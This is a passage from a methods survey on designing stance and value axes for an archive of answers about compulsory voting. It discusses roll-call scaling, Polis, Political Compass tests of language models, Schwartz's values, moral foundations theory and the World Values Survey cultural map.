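For immigration and business ownership in post-communist nations, *r* is −0.118, so the left–right line accounts for 44% of the variation and the protection–freedom line for 56%. Neither line summarizes the two attitudes much better than one attitude alone would. If *r* were 0.5, the left–right line would account for 75% and might be a reasonable summary.

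The left–right line is least informative in the middle. Someone who wants strict immigration rules and state-owned industry is on the right culturally and on the left economically, and averages out at the centre. Someone who wants open borders and private industry also averages out there, though the two disagree about both issues. *How Democracies Polarize* makes the general point that a divided public can look united when researchers project its opinions onto fewer dimensions.

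If a program computes the axis from survey data, a change in the sign of the correlation between economic and cultural views causes a further problem. The line that accounts for the most variation could run from left to right in one country and from protection to freedom in another, so the same bin would hold people with different views. Separate economic and cultural axes avoid this problem because they don't depend on a particular correlation. A for-to-against axis also avoids it and needs fewer cells.

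### Axes computed from votes

Axes can also come from a record of votes, without anyone naming them first. Political scientists do this with roll calls, the recorded votes of a legislature. A common version goes as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each legislator and a column for each vote.
2. Give each legislator *i* a provisional position *xᵢ* on a line, and each vote *j* a dividing point *cⱼ* and a slope *bⱼ*.
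3. Calculate the probability that the legislator votes yes, 1 / (1 + exp(−*bⱼ*(*xᵢ* − *cⱼ*))).
4. Adjust all the positions, dividing points and slopes until the model gives the recorded votes the highest possible probability.
5. Add another dimension if it predicts the votes noticeably better, then look at who sits at each end and name the axes.

An analyst has to decide which end is the left, because the method fits the votes equally well when every position, dividing point and slope changes sign.

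Polis, an open-source consultation platform, does something similar with ordinary citizens. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis consultations with at least 100 participants each. The organiser writes some opening statements, such as "Fines for not voting are fair". Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass, and they can add statements of up to 140 characters. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes how the program turns the votes into a map:

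1. It replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
2. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which participants differ most, and keeps two of them.
3. It sorts the participants into groups according to their places on the resulting map.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that most people vote on only a few statements, so much of the table has to be guessed. Filling the gaps with averages, without further correction, pulls people who voted little towards the middle. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and questions whether the standard method of grouping participants in the last step is a sound way to make sense of a debate.

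Gelauff found that the groups Polis reports depend on the software as well as the voters. Polis can report only two to five groups, whatever people think. It also carries results over from one round of calculation to the next, so an analyst can't reproduce the final groups from the votes alone. He advises organisers to run their own analysis after the consultation closes.

Both methods need many people to vote on many of the same statements, and a new question has no votes. They also place voters on the map, whereas an archive has to place answers. A new answer has no position until people vote on it, which is impractical in a search that generates 2,000 answers. A developer could instead hold one consultation before the search, see which statements divide the participants, and use those to define the stance bins.

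### The dispute over the Political Compass

Using an existing questionnaire seems easier than writing a new one. The Political Compass, which researchers often use to test language models, has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can agree, strongly agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each one, but there is no neutral option. A weighted sum of their answers places them on an economic axis and a social axis, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian.

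Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that 10 of 12 earlier studies had pressed models to pick one of the four options. Without that pressure, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for 76% of the propositions. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions across ten near-identical versions of the prompt.

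Those models are old, but the problem persists. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to agree with statements, which could distort any agree-or-disagree test. Alali and colleagues checked for this by reversing their questions, for example by asking whether Russia was unjustified in attacking Ukraine. This changed the stance in 27 of 216 combinations of model and issue, and a short opposing argument changed it in 45. In 118 combinations, nothing they tried changed the stance. For disputes between countries with different languages, models took opposite stances in the two languages in 36.7% of cases.

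All this instability concerns what a model says when someone asks for its opinion. The judge of an archive reads finished texts, so these results don't show that it would score them wrongly. Other flaws matter more for an archive. A score on the Political Compass requires positions on dozens of issues, but an answer about compulsory voting gives only one. The judge would have to guess the rest from the positions that usually go together in politics, and both Converse and Malka and colleagues found these groupings to be an unreliable guide to what people think.

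The centre of the compass is also hard to interpret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the scoring and gave the test to eight models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, format and language for each condition. Random guessing and moderate answers both average out at the centre, and strong answers in opposite directions can too. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues know of no substantial revision to the propositions since 2001.

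They also asked models to answer from corners of the compass, as a search might do to fill its cells. When told to answer as the "authoritarian left", the models, excluding the smallest, made economic choices in the requested direction 74% of the time and social choices 48% of the time, which is about chance. Asking the largest Gemma model for centrist answers cut its strong economic choices from 61% to 21%, but the share leaning left fell only from 71% to 64%. A search that requests "centrist" answers could therefore get milder versions of the same position.

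*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the questionnaire but concedes that fixed choices miss the reasoning behind an opinion. It defends the test as a consistent and manageable basis for comparing models on a large scale. Debevc and colleagues' results partly support this defence. Changing the language typically moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, and usually left the different political roles in the same order. Even in Röttger and colleagues' rewording test, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter. So researchers can use the test to compare models if they average over enough versions of it. But averaging doesn't help an archive, which has to place each answer individually.

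### Positions that do not lie on a line

A for-to-against axis doesn't fully capture conditional support, because conditions differ in kind as well as degree. One answer might accept compulsory voting in national elections only, and another might accept it everywhere as long as there are no fines. Neither is obviously closer to "yes". Labels based on phrasing can also separate answers that agree. "Yes, but only in national elections" and "no, except in national elections" would lead to the same law, so the judge needs a rule, such as labelling each answer by the law that would result.

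Third options don't fit well on a single axis from "yes" to "no". Someone who wants to make election day a public holiday, and leave voting voluntary, opposes compulsion but shares the aim of higher turnout. *Multipolar social systems* (2022) places opinions with three poles on a triangle, with the poles equally far apart. In its data on Spanish politics from December 2015, the best single line accounted for only 46% of the variation in opinions. For the voting question, the corners could be compulsion, the present voluntary system and a holiday, and each answer would go to the nearest corner. This takes three bins, as many as "yes", "no" and "balanced", but it works only if the developer knows the main alternatives beforehand.

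Other answers reject the question. An answer might claim that turnout is a distraction as long as the parties offer no real choice, and that forcing people to vote would only hide the problem. Such an answer takes a definite position, but on a different issue, so it needs its own label.

Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid answers from their unforced test. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion, yet 63 went on to argue both sides and 22 argued for one. Only six refused to answer. A disclaimer is therefore a poor guide to stance, so the judge should label the argument that follows it.

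*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) measures commitment separately from political leaning. Its judges rated commitment from 0, for a refusal or no stance, to 5, for a strong stance with a commitment to act. Models averaged 3.08 when asked directly about a political topic and 4.47 in role-plays that pressed them to decide, so a search can probably get committed answers by asking for them. The judges also rated leaning from −100 (right) to 100 (left) and gave a deliberately balanced text an average of 15.5, so even a two-sided answer may not score in the middle of a left–right axis.

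Commitment would be awkward as a full axis, because an answer with no stance can't be for or against anything. Five stances would give five cells at zero commitment, and the same refusal would fit all of them. A refusal also appeals to no value, so it has no natural place on the value axis either. A developer who wants to keep a refusal needs only a single slot for it outside the grid.

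## Surveys of human values: Schwartz values and moral foundations

A value axis needs a list of values, and psychologists have tested two such lists on many thousands of people. One comes from Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and covers whatever people treat as important in life, from pleasure to protecting nature. The four groups and 19 values in the grid calculations above match his theory. The other, from moral foundations theory, covers only the concerns people draw on when they judge right and wrong.

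### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz introduced ten values in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), with evidence from 20 countries. He defines a value as a desirable goal that applies in many situations, varies in importance and guides how people live. This definition includes security and independence but excludes thirst. His *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) defines the ten values roughly as follows.

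| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge | openness to change |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | personal success by social standards | self-enhancement |
| Power | status and control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
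| Security | safety and stability for society and oneself | conservation |
| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking social rules | conservation |
| Tradition | respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | conservation |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one knows well | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | self-transcendence |

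The rows follow the order of values around a circle, so universalism at the bottom is next to self-direction at the top. People can easily pursue neighbouring values together. Someone who seeks success often gains status too, so achievement is next to power. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when efforts to get ahead leave less time for helping others. Tradition and conformity lie in the same direction from the centre, with tradition farther out.

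The boundaries between values are less definite than they look in the table. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) points out that Schwartz called his division of the circle arbitrary from the start. He thinks of values as a continuum, like colours that shade into one another.

### How the ratings produce a circle

For the 1994 paper, Schwartz and local researchers surveyed 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students. They processed each sample in four steps:

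1. Each respondent rates 56 specific values, such as "social order" or "an exciting life", as guiding principles in their life, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance).
2. For every pair of values, a program calculates how strongly the ratings correlate.
3. The program places the 56 values as points on a flat map, so that values with higher correlations lie closer together. Statisticians call this multidimensional scaling.
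4. The researchers draw boundaries on the map and check whether the regions match the ten values. A region counts as a match if they had linked at least 70% of its points to that value beforehand.

All ten values had their own regions in 29% of the samples. In another 39%, eight had their own regions and the other two were mixed together. In 84% of samples, every value had either its own region or one it shared with a neighbour. The two broad oppositions were more stable. Openness to change was opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement was opposite self-transcendence in 94.

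The people who drew the boundaries knew the theory, which makes a match easier to find. But Schwartz also counted how many swaps of neighbouring regions would turn each map into the predicted order, and all but one sample needed significantly fewer than a random order would. Schwartz considered spirituality as an eleventh value, but dropped it because only 42% of samples showed a region for it, even under a looser rule.

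The map shows only which pairs of values correlate more and which less, so people who rate one value highly don't necessarily reject the value opposite it. In the 2012 study, Schwartz and colleagues allowed for people's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and the correlations between values still averaged about 0.18 in the better of their two data sets. Many people therefore care about values that the theory places far apart.

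### Nineteen narrower values

In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values. They split universalism into concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance. They also split security into personal and societal security, and self-direction into freedom of thought and freedom of action. They added values such as humility and face, which means protecting one's public image.

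The new questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value, and respondents say how similar each person is to them. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes a typical item from the later revised version, "It is important to her to care for nature". The 2012 study collected answers from 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two thirds of them students.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether a grouping chosen in advance can reproduce the correlations between the questions. The first attempt scored 0.87 on one common measure of fit, below the usual threshold of 0.90. After they dropped nine questions and moved one to another value, the score rose to 0.92 in one data set and 0.89 in the other. They made these changes after seeing the data, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new samples.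 In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch later tested a revised questionnaire on 53,472 people. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups.

A developer can choose how finely to divide the circle. In the 2012 data, the 19 values could be merged back into the original ten in 13 of the 15 samples and into the four groups in all 15. The finer distinctions disappear with less data. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes studies in which a 21-question version of the survey could separate only seven values.

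Whether a finer division is worthwhile depends on the question. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued societal security tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, while valuing personal security made no difference. An archive on immigration with a single security bin would make an argument about public order compete with one about personal safety, although the two appeal to different people. Personal safety hardly comes up in arguments about compulsory voting, so splitting security there would add cells for little benefit.

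### Three ways to encode a circle

Schwartz's circle gives values an order, which a nominal axis lacks, but a straight axis can't represent that order. Suppose we treat liberty as self-direction, equality as universalism and duty as conformity. Equality then lies between liberty and duty in one direction around the circle, and power and security lie between them in the other.

A straight axis has to cut the circle somewhere. If it follows the table from self-direction to universalism, it puts these two neighbours at opposite ends. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* gives an example of how this affects the data. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people said whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who valued hedonism and universalism more tended to agree, while those who valued conformity and tradition more tended to disagree. On the straight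 axis, agreement would be high near the start, fall, and rise again at the end.

A more promising design uses the two broad oppositions as two axes. Let *x* run from conservation (−1) to openness to change (1), and *y* from self-enhancement (−1) to self-transcendence (1). An answer that rests on one value at angle *θ* lies at

*x* = cos *θ*, *y* = sin *θ*, so that *x*² + *y*² = 1

The two numbers aren't independent, because an answer at either end of one axis must be in the middle of the other. With five equal bins on each axis, the circle passes through the 16 outer cells of the grid and misses the nine inner ones.

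Answers that combine several values can reach the inner cells, but very different answers may then share a cell. If an answer's position is the average of its values' positions, an answer that appeals equally to liberty and duty combines openness with conservation and lands at (0, 0). One that appeals equally to equality and national power combines self-transcendence with self-enhancement and lands there too. The search would keep only one of these two answers, even though they have no value in common. An answer that appeals to no value would probably also land at (0, 0).

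A third encoding stores a weight for every value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) scores texts this way, from −10 to 10 on each of Schwartz's values and each moral foundation. The weights distinguish the liberty-and-duty answer from the equality-and-power answer, and they can show that an answer argues against a value. However, a judge must give many accurate scores, and when Kim and colleagues had several models rate the same texts directly, the models often disagreed about whether a score was positive or negative.

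| Encoding | Stored for each answer | Value cells | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant value | one name | 4, 10 or 19 | ignores secondary values |
| Two polar axes | two numbers | 25, with five bins per axis | puts different mixtures together |
| A weight for each value | 10 or 19 numbers | 59,049, with three levels for each of ten values | far too many cells for a text search |

The dominant value is the most practical choice for a grid because it matches the definition of value emphasis and needs few cells. Weights are more useful for inspecting a finished archive, for example to see whether every answer filed under equality also appeals to security.

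When the bins are single values, a developer who needs fewer of them could still use the circle, by merging values one step apart. If *K* values are numbered in order round the circle, the distance in steps between values *i* and *j* is the smaller of |*i* − *j*| and *K* − |*i* − *j*|. With ten values, self-direction and universalism are one step apart, and self-direction and security are five. These distances are only approximate, since the gaps round the circle may be unequal. In all 15 samples from 2012, benevolence and universalism also appeared in the reverse of the predicted order.

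### Moral foundations theory

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed moral foundations theory to explain why people disagree about morality. They proposed that people everywhere share a few kinds of moral intuition, which evolved in response to recurring problems of social life, but that cultures weigh them differently (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*). The original list had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers have since proposed others, including liberty, honour and ownership.

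*Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality* describes the two halves of the original 30-item questionnaire. In one, respondents say how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgments, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. In the other, they agree or disagree with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn".

In *Morality beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) used data from 25 populations to develop a second version of the questionnaire, with 36 items. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the societies that psychologists study most. They found that fairness covers two separate concerns, equality and proportionality, and kept the other four foundations. The definitions below follow *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions*,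 and the arguments are invented.

| Foundation | Concern | A case for compulsory voting |
|---|---|---|
| Care | protecting people from harm | Governments cut help for sick people who don't vote. |
| Equality | equal treatment and equal outcomes | Each citizen should have the same influence. |
| Proportionality | rewards and punishments that people deserve | Those who enjoy the benefits of democracy should do their share. |
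| Loyalty | the group and patriotism | Voting is the least we can do for our country. |
| Authority | hierarchy, respect and order | A government needs a high turnout to command respect. |
| Purity | cleanliness and sacredness | The vote is sacred, and neglecting it is a disgrace. |

With the original five foundations, the equality and proportionality arguments would share the fairness bin, so the archive would keep only one of them. The two arguments appeal to different readers, since a sceptic about equal outcomes might still think that people who benefit from an institution should contribute to it.

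### How the foundations group together

In some samples, the old questionnaire measured its foundations inconsistently. Researchers assess consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers to the questions on a scale agree well with one another. Musa and colleagues report values from 0.24 for loyalty to 0.69 for fairness. Other samples produced higher values, such as 0.76 to 0.83 for loyalty in an experiment described in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*.

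Factor analysis of the new questionnaire supports six foundations, which fall into two larger groups. Care and equality form the individualizing group, which concerns protecting individuals. Proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity form the binding group, which mostly concerns the cohesion of communities. Equality and proportionality, which used to be a single fairness foundation, are therefore in different groups. Loyalty may also need to be split, and Musa and colleagues plan to test whether loyalty to one's country is separate from loyalty to other groups.

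Unlike the poles of Schwartz's circle, these two groups are not opposites. *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality* reports a correlation of −0.12 between them among 110 people, which was not statistically significant. If larger samples confirm this, two scales from low to high would suit the groups better than one scale running from individualizing to binding. An answer arguing that compulsory voting protects the poor and honours the nation, for instance, could then score high on both. If the axis instead recorded only the dominant foundation, a judge would have to choose one of the two.

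Studies of American politics made the theory well known. Liberals tend to put care and fairness well above the other foundations, while conservatives weigh all five more equally. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports that liberals again valued care and equality more on the newer questionnaire. Musa and colleagues expect conservatives in Germany to score higher on proportionality and the other binding foundations, but had not yet collected data when they published their plan.

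These links are often weak. Musa and colleagues set 0.15 as the smallest correlation that would confirm their predictions, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 2% of the variation between people. *Remapping the foundations of morality* cites a meta-analysis in which the foundations barely correlated with political orientation in Black samples. A developer therefore can't substitute foundations for a left–right axis, or assume that an archive with every foundation covers the political spectrum.

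### Are the foundations separate, and is harm behind them all?

Critics have questioned whether the foundations are basic parts of the moral mind. According to *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Suhler and Churchland asked what justified choosing these five as foundational, and Curry and colleagues raised a related objection. Supporters can reply that the list is open to revision, as when Atari and colleagues split fairness, but a theory that can always add a foundation is harder to test. Factor analysis doesn't settle whether the foundations are basic, because answers about authority and purity might correlate either because one mental mechanism produces both or because the same churches and families teach both. An archive doesn't need to resolve this question, since its bins only have to separate arguments that readers would tell apart.

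The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues object more broadly, arguing that people judge an act wrong when they see someone causing harm to a victim. On this view, people who condemn offences against loyalty or purity see harm in those too, perhaps to the community or to the soul. Defenders of the foundations reply that people often still condemn a disgusting act after agreeing that it hurt nobody, and that talk of harm may be a justification they think of afterwards. Gray and colleagues answer that people don't really believe the act was harmless, even when the story they are asked to judge says it was.

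This dispute affects how a judge should label answers. Almost any political argument mentions harm to someone. It might say that low turnout harms the poor, that fines harm the people who must pay them, or that apathy harms the nation. If the judge labels every answer that mentions harm as care, most answers will get that label. It would be better for the judge to ask why the harm matters in the argument. An answer that says low turnout leaves some citizens with less influence than others rests on equality, even if it also describes how they suffer.

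### The four voting answers in both systems

The table below labels the same four answers about compulsory voting that illustrated the stance axes. The labels are judgments based on the definitions above, and readers could dispute some of them.

| Answer | Schwartz, 19 values | Schwartz, four groups | Moral foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, because poorer citizens vote less and governments neglect them | universalism (concern for equality and justice) | self-transcendence | equality |
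| Yes, because citizens owe their country a duty | conformity to rules | conservation | loyalty |
| No, because fines would fall hardest on the poor | universalism (concern for equality and justice) | self-transcendence | care |
| No, because the government meddles too much already | self-direction (freedom of action) | openness to change | none of the six |

Schwartz's system gives the two answers about the poor the same value, because his definition of that value combines equality, justice and protection for all people. Moral foundations theory can separate the unequal influence in the first answer from the hardship in the third. But the distinction is subtle, and a judge who reads the fines as an unequal burden would label both answers "equality".

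Schwartz's broader category causes no problem for these two answers if stance is another axis, because their stances already put them in different cells. It can cause a problem for answers on the same side. For example, the care and equality arguments in the table of foundations both support compulsory voting, and both fall under concern for equality and justice in Schwartz's list. In an archive built on his 19 values, they would compete for one cell if they had the same tone.

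In other cases, Schwartz's system makes the finer distinction. One supporter might argue that citizens should obey the electoral law, and another that high turnout keeps the country stable. Schwartz has separate values for these arguments, conformity to rules and societal security, while the authority foundation covers both respect for authority and the maintenance of order. The duty answer is also ambiguous, since it counts as loyalty if the debt is to the nation, authority if the point is obedience, and proportionality if citizens owe something in return for what they receive.

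The last answer shows a more serious gap, because personal freedom is central to the case against compulsory voting and the revised questionnaire has no foundation for it. A judge who had to pick one of the six foundations might choose proportionality for one answer that argues from freedom and care for the next. Adding the proposed liberty foundation solves this problem, though the questionnaire doesn't measure it.

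Schwartz's list has the opposite problem, because it includes goals that rarely support a position on public policy. It is hard to write a serious case for or against compulsory voting that rests mainly on pleasure, excitement or saving face. With five stances and three tones, 2,000 attempts would give about seven per cell for his 19 values, 13 for his original ten, and 19 for the six foundations plus liberty. For compulsory voting, the foundations plus liberty would be a better starting point than all 19 values. Achievement, pleasure and security would be obvious values to include for a question about careers or retirement.

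### Ratings of values and the arguments people use

In all the surveys above, people report how important something is to them or how relevant it is to their moral judgments. They don't write arguments or sort them by the value they rest on. Using the surveys' categories for an archive assumes that the reasons people give differ in the same ways as their priorities.

Stated values predict some opinions. In the 2012 study, Schwartz and colleagues asked respondents whether it is hard to get ahead in life without lots of money. The original values explained 14.3% of the variation in the answers and the narrower values explained 16.5%, leaving most of it unexplained. *Remapping the foundations of morality* cites evidence that foundation scores improve predictions of how people vote, even after researchers account for demographics. These results link values to positions, but not to the reasons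 people give for them.

Ratings also depend on who would benefit. In the experiment on ideological identification, some participants answered the usual foundation questions, and others answered versions that named a group. For example, the general statement about justice became one about justice for liberals, for conservatives or for middle-class people. The link between ideology and the foundations changed with the group named. Arguments about compulsory voting usually name a group too, such as the poor, the young or the politically uninterested. Someone who rates equality highly in general may not favor an equality argument made on behalf of a group they dislike.

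The average importance people give a value is an equally poor guide to which bins an archive needs. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that people almost everywhere rate benevolence, self-direction and universalism highest. In the six-point version of the 2012 survey, caring for people close to oneself averaged 5.41 and control over resources averaged 3.05. Few people say power is important to them, but a writer can still argue that compulsory voting would strengthen the nation. Although almost everyone values caring for family and friends, it is seldom the main reason for an electoral law.

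The conflicts on Schwartz's circle may not hold in arguments either. He derives them from what happens when people act on two goals at once, such as following every rule and living as they please. But a writer can appeal to both goals by arguing that citizens have a duty to vote because their freedom depends on it. To find which foundations appear in a text, researchers use other tools, such as the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* suggests for studying historical documents. A word list would find both "duty" and "freedom" in the voting argument, but someone would still have to read it to decide which of them it mainly rests on.

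## Cross-national surveys and cultural coverage

Psychologists drew up Schwartz's values and the moral foundations as lists and then tested them. The axes from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative samples in 97 countries, are instead computed from differences between countries. A developer with readers in many countries might hope that these axes suit all of them.

### How the cultural map works

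The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use ten questions to place countries on a map with two dimensions. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) links the first dimension to industrialisation and the second to the growth of wealthy societies where people take survival for granted.

| Dimension | Questions |
|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | importance of God; respect for authority; national pride; whether abortion is justifiable; whether children should learn obedience or independence |
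| Survival to self-expression | happiness; trust in other people; signing petitions; whether homosexuality is justifiable; whether security matters more than free speech and participation |

The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Interviewers put the questions to a sample of people in each country.
2. Analysts average the answers within each country, which turns the country into a row of ten numbers.
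3. They rescale the numbers so that every question has the same spread across countries.
4. They apply principal component analysis, as Polis does to votes, or the closely related factor analysis, and keep the two main directions.
5. The analysts rotate these directions until each question belongs mainly to one of them, a step that *World Value Survey Data* calls varimax rotation, and then name the dimensions.

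The two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on the ten questions. Countries' positions are also stable, with correlations between one round of the survey and the next of 0.92 on the first dimension and 0.95 on the second.

### Why countries and people can differ along different lines

Step 2 removes all the disagreement inside each country. We can write one person's answer as the country's average plus that person's deviation from it. Across everyone surveyed, the covariance of two answers (how far they rise and fall together) then has two parts:

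total covariance = covariance of the country averages + covariance of the deviations

The map uses only the first part. In the invented example below, people in three countries rate their national pride and the importance of God from 1 to 10.

| Country | Half the people (pride, God) | The other half (pride, God) | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |
| B | 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |
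| C | 9, 5 | 5, 9 | 7, 7 |

Pride and religion are perfectly correlated across the countries, so the analysis would merge them into one dimension. Within each country, however, the prouder half of the population is the less religious half, and both halves get the same average score on the merged dimension. If an archive for country B used this dimension as its value axis, it would put a patriotic argument for compulsory voting in the same bin as a religious one, although the two arguments appeal to opposite halves of the country.

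Inglehart and Welzel accept that a relationship found across countries need not hold across individuals. They defend national averages as facts about societies, and argue that differences between countries are far larger than those within them. On their map, university-educated Americans are 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans as from other Americans. Inglehart and Baker (2000) likewise found in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* that members of different religions in the same society differ much less than societies do.

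These comparisons use averages of large groups, and individuals can fall anywhere on the map. But if opposing groups within a country sit close together on the map, its dimensions are a poor way to separate their arguments. They are better suited to checking whether a collection of archives leans towards the outlook of rich countries.

### Measurement invariance

Comparing countries also requires a questionnaire to work in the same way in each of them. Cieciuch and Davidov stress that researchers must test this property, called measurement invariance, and cannot simply assume it. The tests usually model a person's answer to a question as

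answer = *τ* + *λ* × value + error

Here "value" is how much the person cares about something, such as tradition. The loading *λ* is how much the expected answer rises when the value rises by one unit, and the intercept *τ* is the expected answer when the value is zero. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition* distinguishes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must match across countries | What researchers can then compare |
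|---|---|---|
| Configural | which questions belong to which value | whether people distinguish the same values |
| Metric | the loadings as well | correlations and regression coefficients |
| Scalar | the intercepts as well | average scores |

Suppose people in two countries care equally about duty, at a level of 3, and the loading is 1 in both. If the intercept is 2.0 in one country and 2.5 in the other, perhaps because of the translation, the average answers will be 5.0 and 5.5. People in the second country will seem to care more about duty, although they don't. Comparisons between people in the same country remain sound.

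*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes European studies in which the 21-question version of Schwartz's survey reached metric invariance, the middle level, but not scalar invariance for the seven values the researchers could separate. So researchers could compare how strongly tradition predicts support for compulsory voting in Poland and Portugal, but they would have weak grounds for saying that Poles value tradition more. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale*, cite such failures of invariance as a reason for testing the newer 19-value questionnaire. According to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, researchers have validated Schwartz's theory in more than 80 countries, but Chinese validation studies disagree.

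For moral foundations, two tests of the short questionnaire reached different conclusions. *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries* (Iurino and Saucier, 2018) found no invariance. According to *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, the five-foundation model failed in most of those countries because some foundations correlated too highly to count as separate. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* used data from 30 societies and supported the five foundations, but the loadings differed between Western and other samples. Even if this more favourable result is right, comparing Western and other societies on correlations is risky, and comparing them on averages is riskier.

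The longer questionnaire has done better in several studies, including one of Black and White Americans. But these studies mostly compared the sexes or groups within one country, so they don't settle the disagreement about countries.

An archive can work with less than scalar invariance because its judge sorts texts by written definitions, which don't depend on how Poles and Portuguese use a rating scale. The stricter levels of invariance matter when a developer uses survey averages to decide how much weight to give each value in each country's archive.

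### What Western samples may miss

Critics suspect that the lists reflect the concerns of the people researchers first studied. Iurino and Saucier note that in a key study behind the original moral foundations questionnaire, 80% of respondents were from the United States and 87% were White. All spoke English, and most were highly educated. Mohammad Atari told PsyPost that his main goal in developing the second questionnaire was to get beyond this kind of sample.

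The World Values Survey had a similar gap. *Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) reports that the survey's early rounds over-represented rich countries. The first three rounds covered only five predominantly Islamic societies, and three of these (Turkey, Albania and Azerbaijan) had been under governments that worked hard to reduce Islam's influence.

Critics could point to four concerns: honour, filial duty, harmony and ubuntu. Filial duty means respect and care for parents and elders. Harmony here means keeping relations within a community peaceful. Ubuntu is a southern African idea that people become fully human through other people. The arguments in the table are invented, and their placements are judgments based on the definitions of the two systems.

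| Concern | Argument about compulsory voting | Among Schwartz's 19 values | Among the moral foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour | Yes, because empty polling stations shame us before other nations. | face | loyalty |
| Filial duty | Yes, because our parents fought for the vote and we dishonour them by wasting it. | tradition or conformity | loyalty or authority |
| Harmony | No, because fines would set neighbours against each other. | conformity or societal security | care, or none |
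| Ubuntu | Yes, because we are citizens through one another and each absence diminishes everyone. | benevolence or universalism | loyalty or equality |

Most of these arguments fit somewhere in both systems, but they share a category with other arguments. If the moral foundations were the bins, the honour argument would compete with the filial argument and any ordinary appeal to patriotism for the same bin.

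Some evidence suggests that these concerns deserve attention. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, counted 13 articles that measured filial piety, compared with 10 on moral foundations and 34 on Schwartz's values. Honour appears in the title of Miguel Basáñez's *A World of Three Cultures: Honor, Achievement and Joy*, a book in the World Values Survey's list of publications. Neither fact shows that filial piety or honour forms a separate category in people's arguments.

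Defenders of the general systems reply that the same structure recurs across samples. Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation held in nearly all his early samples, and the revised questionnaire, in 32 language versions, did well in most of the groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch surveyed. Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions reappeared after the survey added 23 countries. They also note that Schwartz found similar groupings of countries using different questions and samples.

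This is good evidence that the categories mean something in many places, but it can't show that the list is complete. A factor analysis can only find structure in answers to the questions researchers asked. If a questionnaire has no question about shaming one's family, the answers can have the same structure in every country and still not reflect that concern. So the critics may be right that the list has omissions, even if the structure is shared across countries as the defenders say.

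### Language models on the cultural map

Researchers also use the map to ask which culture a language model resembles. An earlier study placed several GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test with 12 models in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, building the map from 88 countries' data. They asked each model the ten questions with 30 versions of the instructions, covering three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) and ten descriptions of the person the model should speak as. They also repeated one version ten times to measure random variation.

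For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*_seed + *σ*_prompt) / *σ*_models

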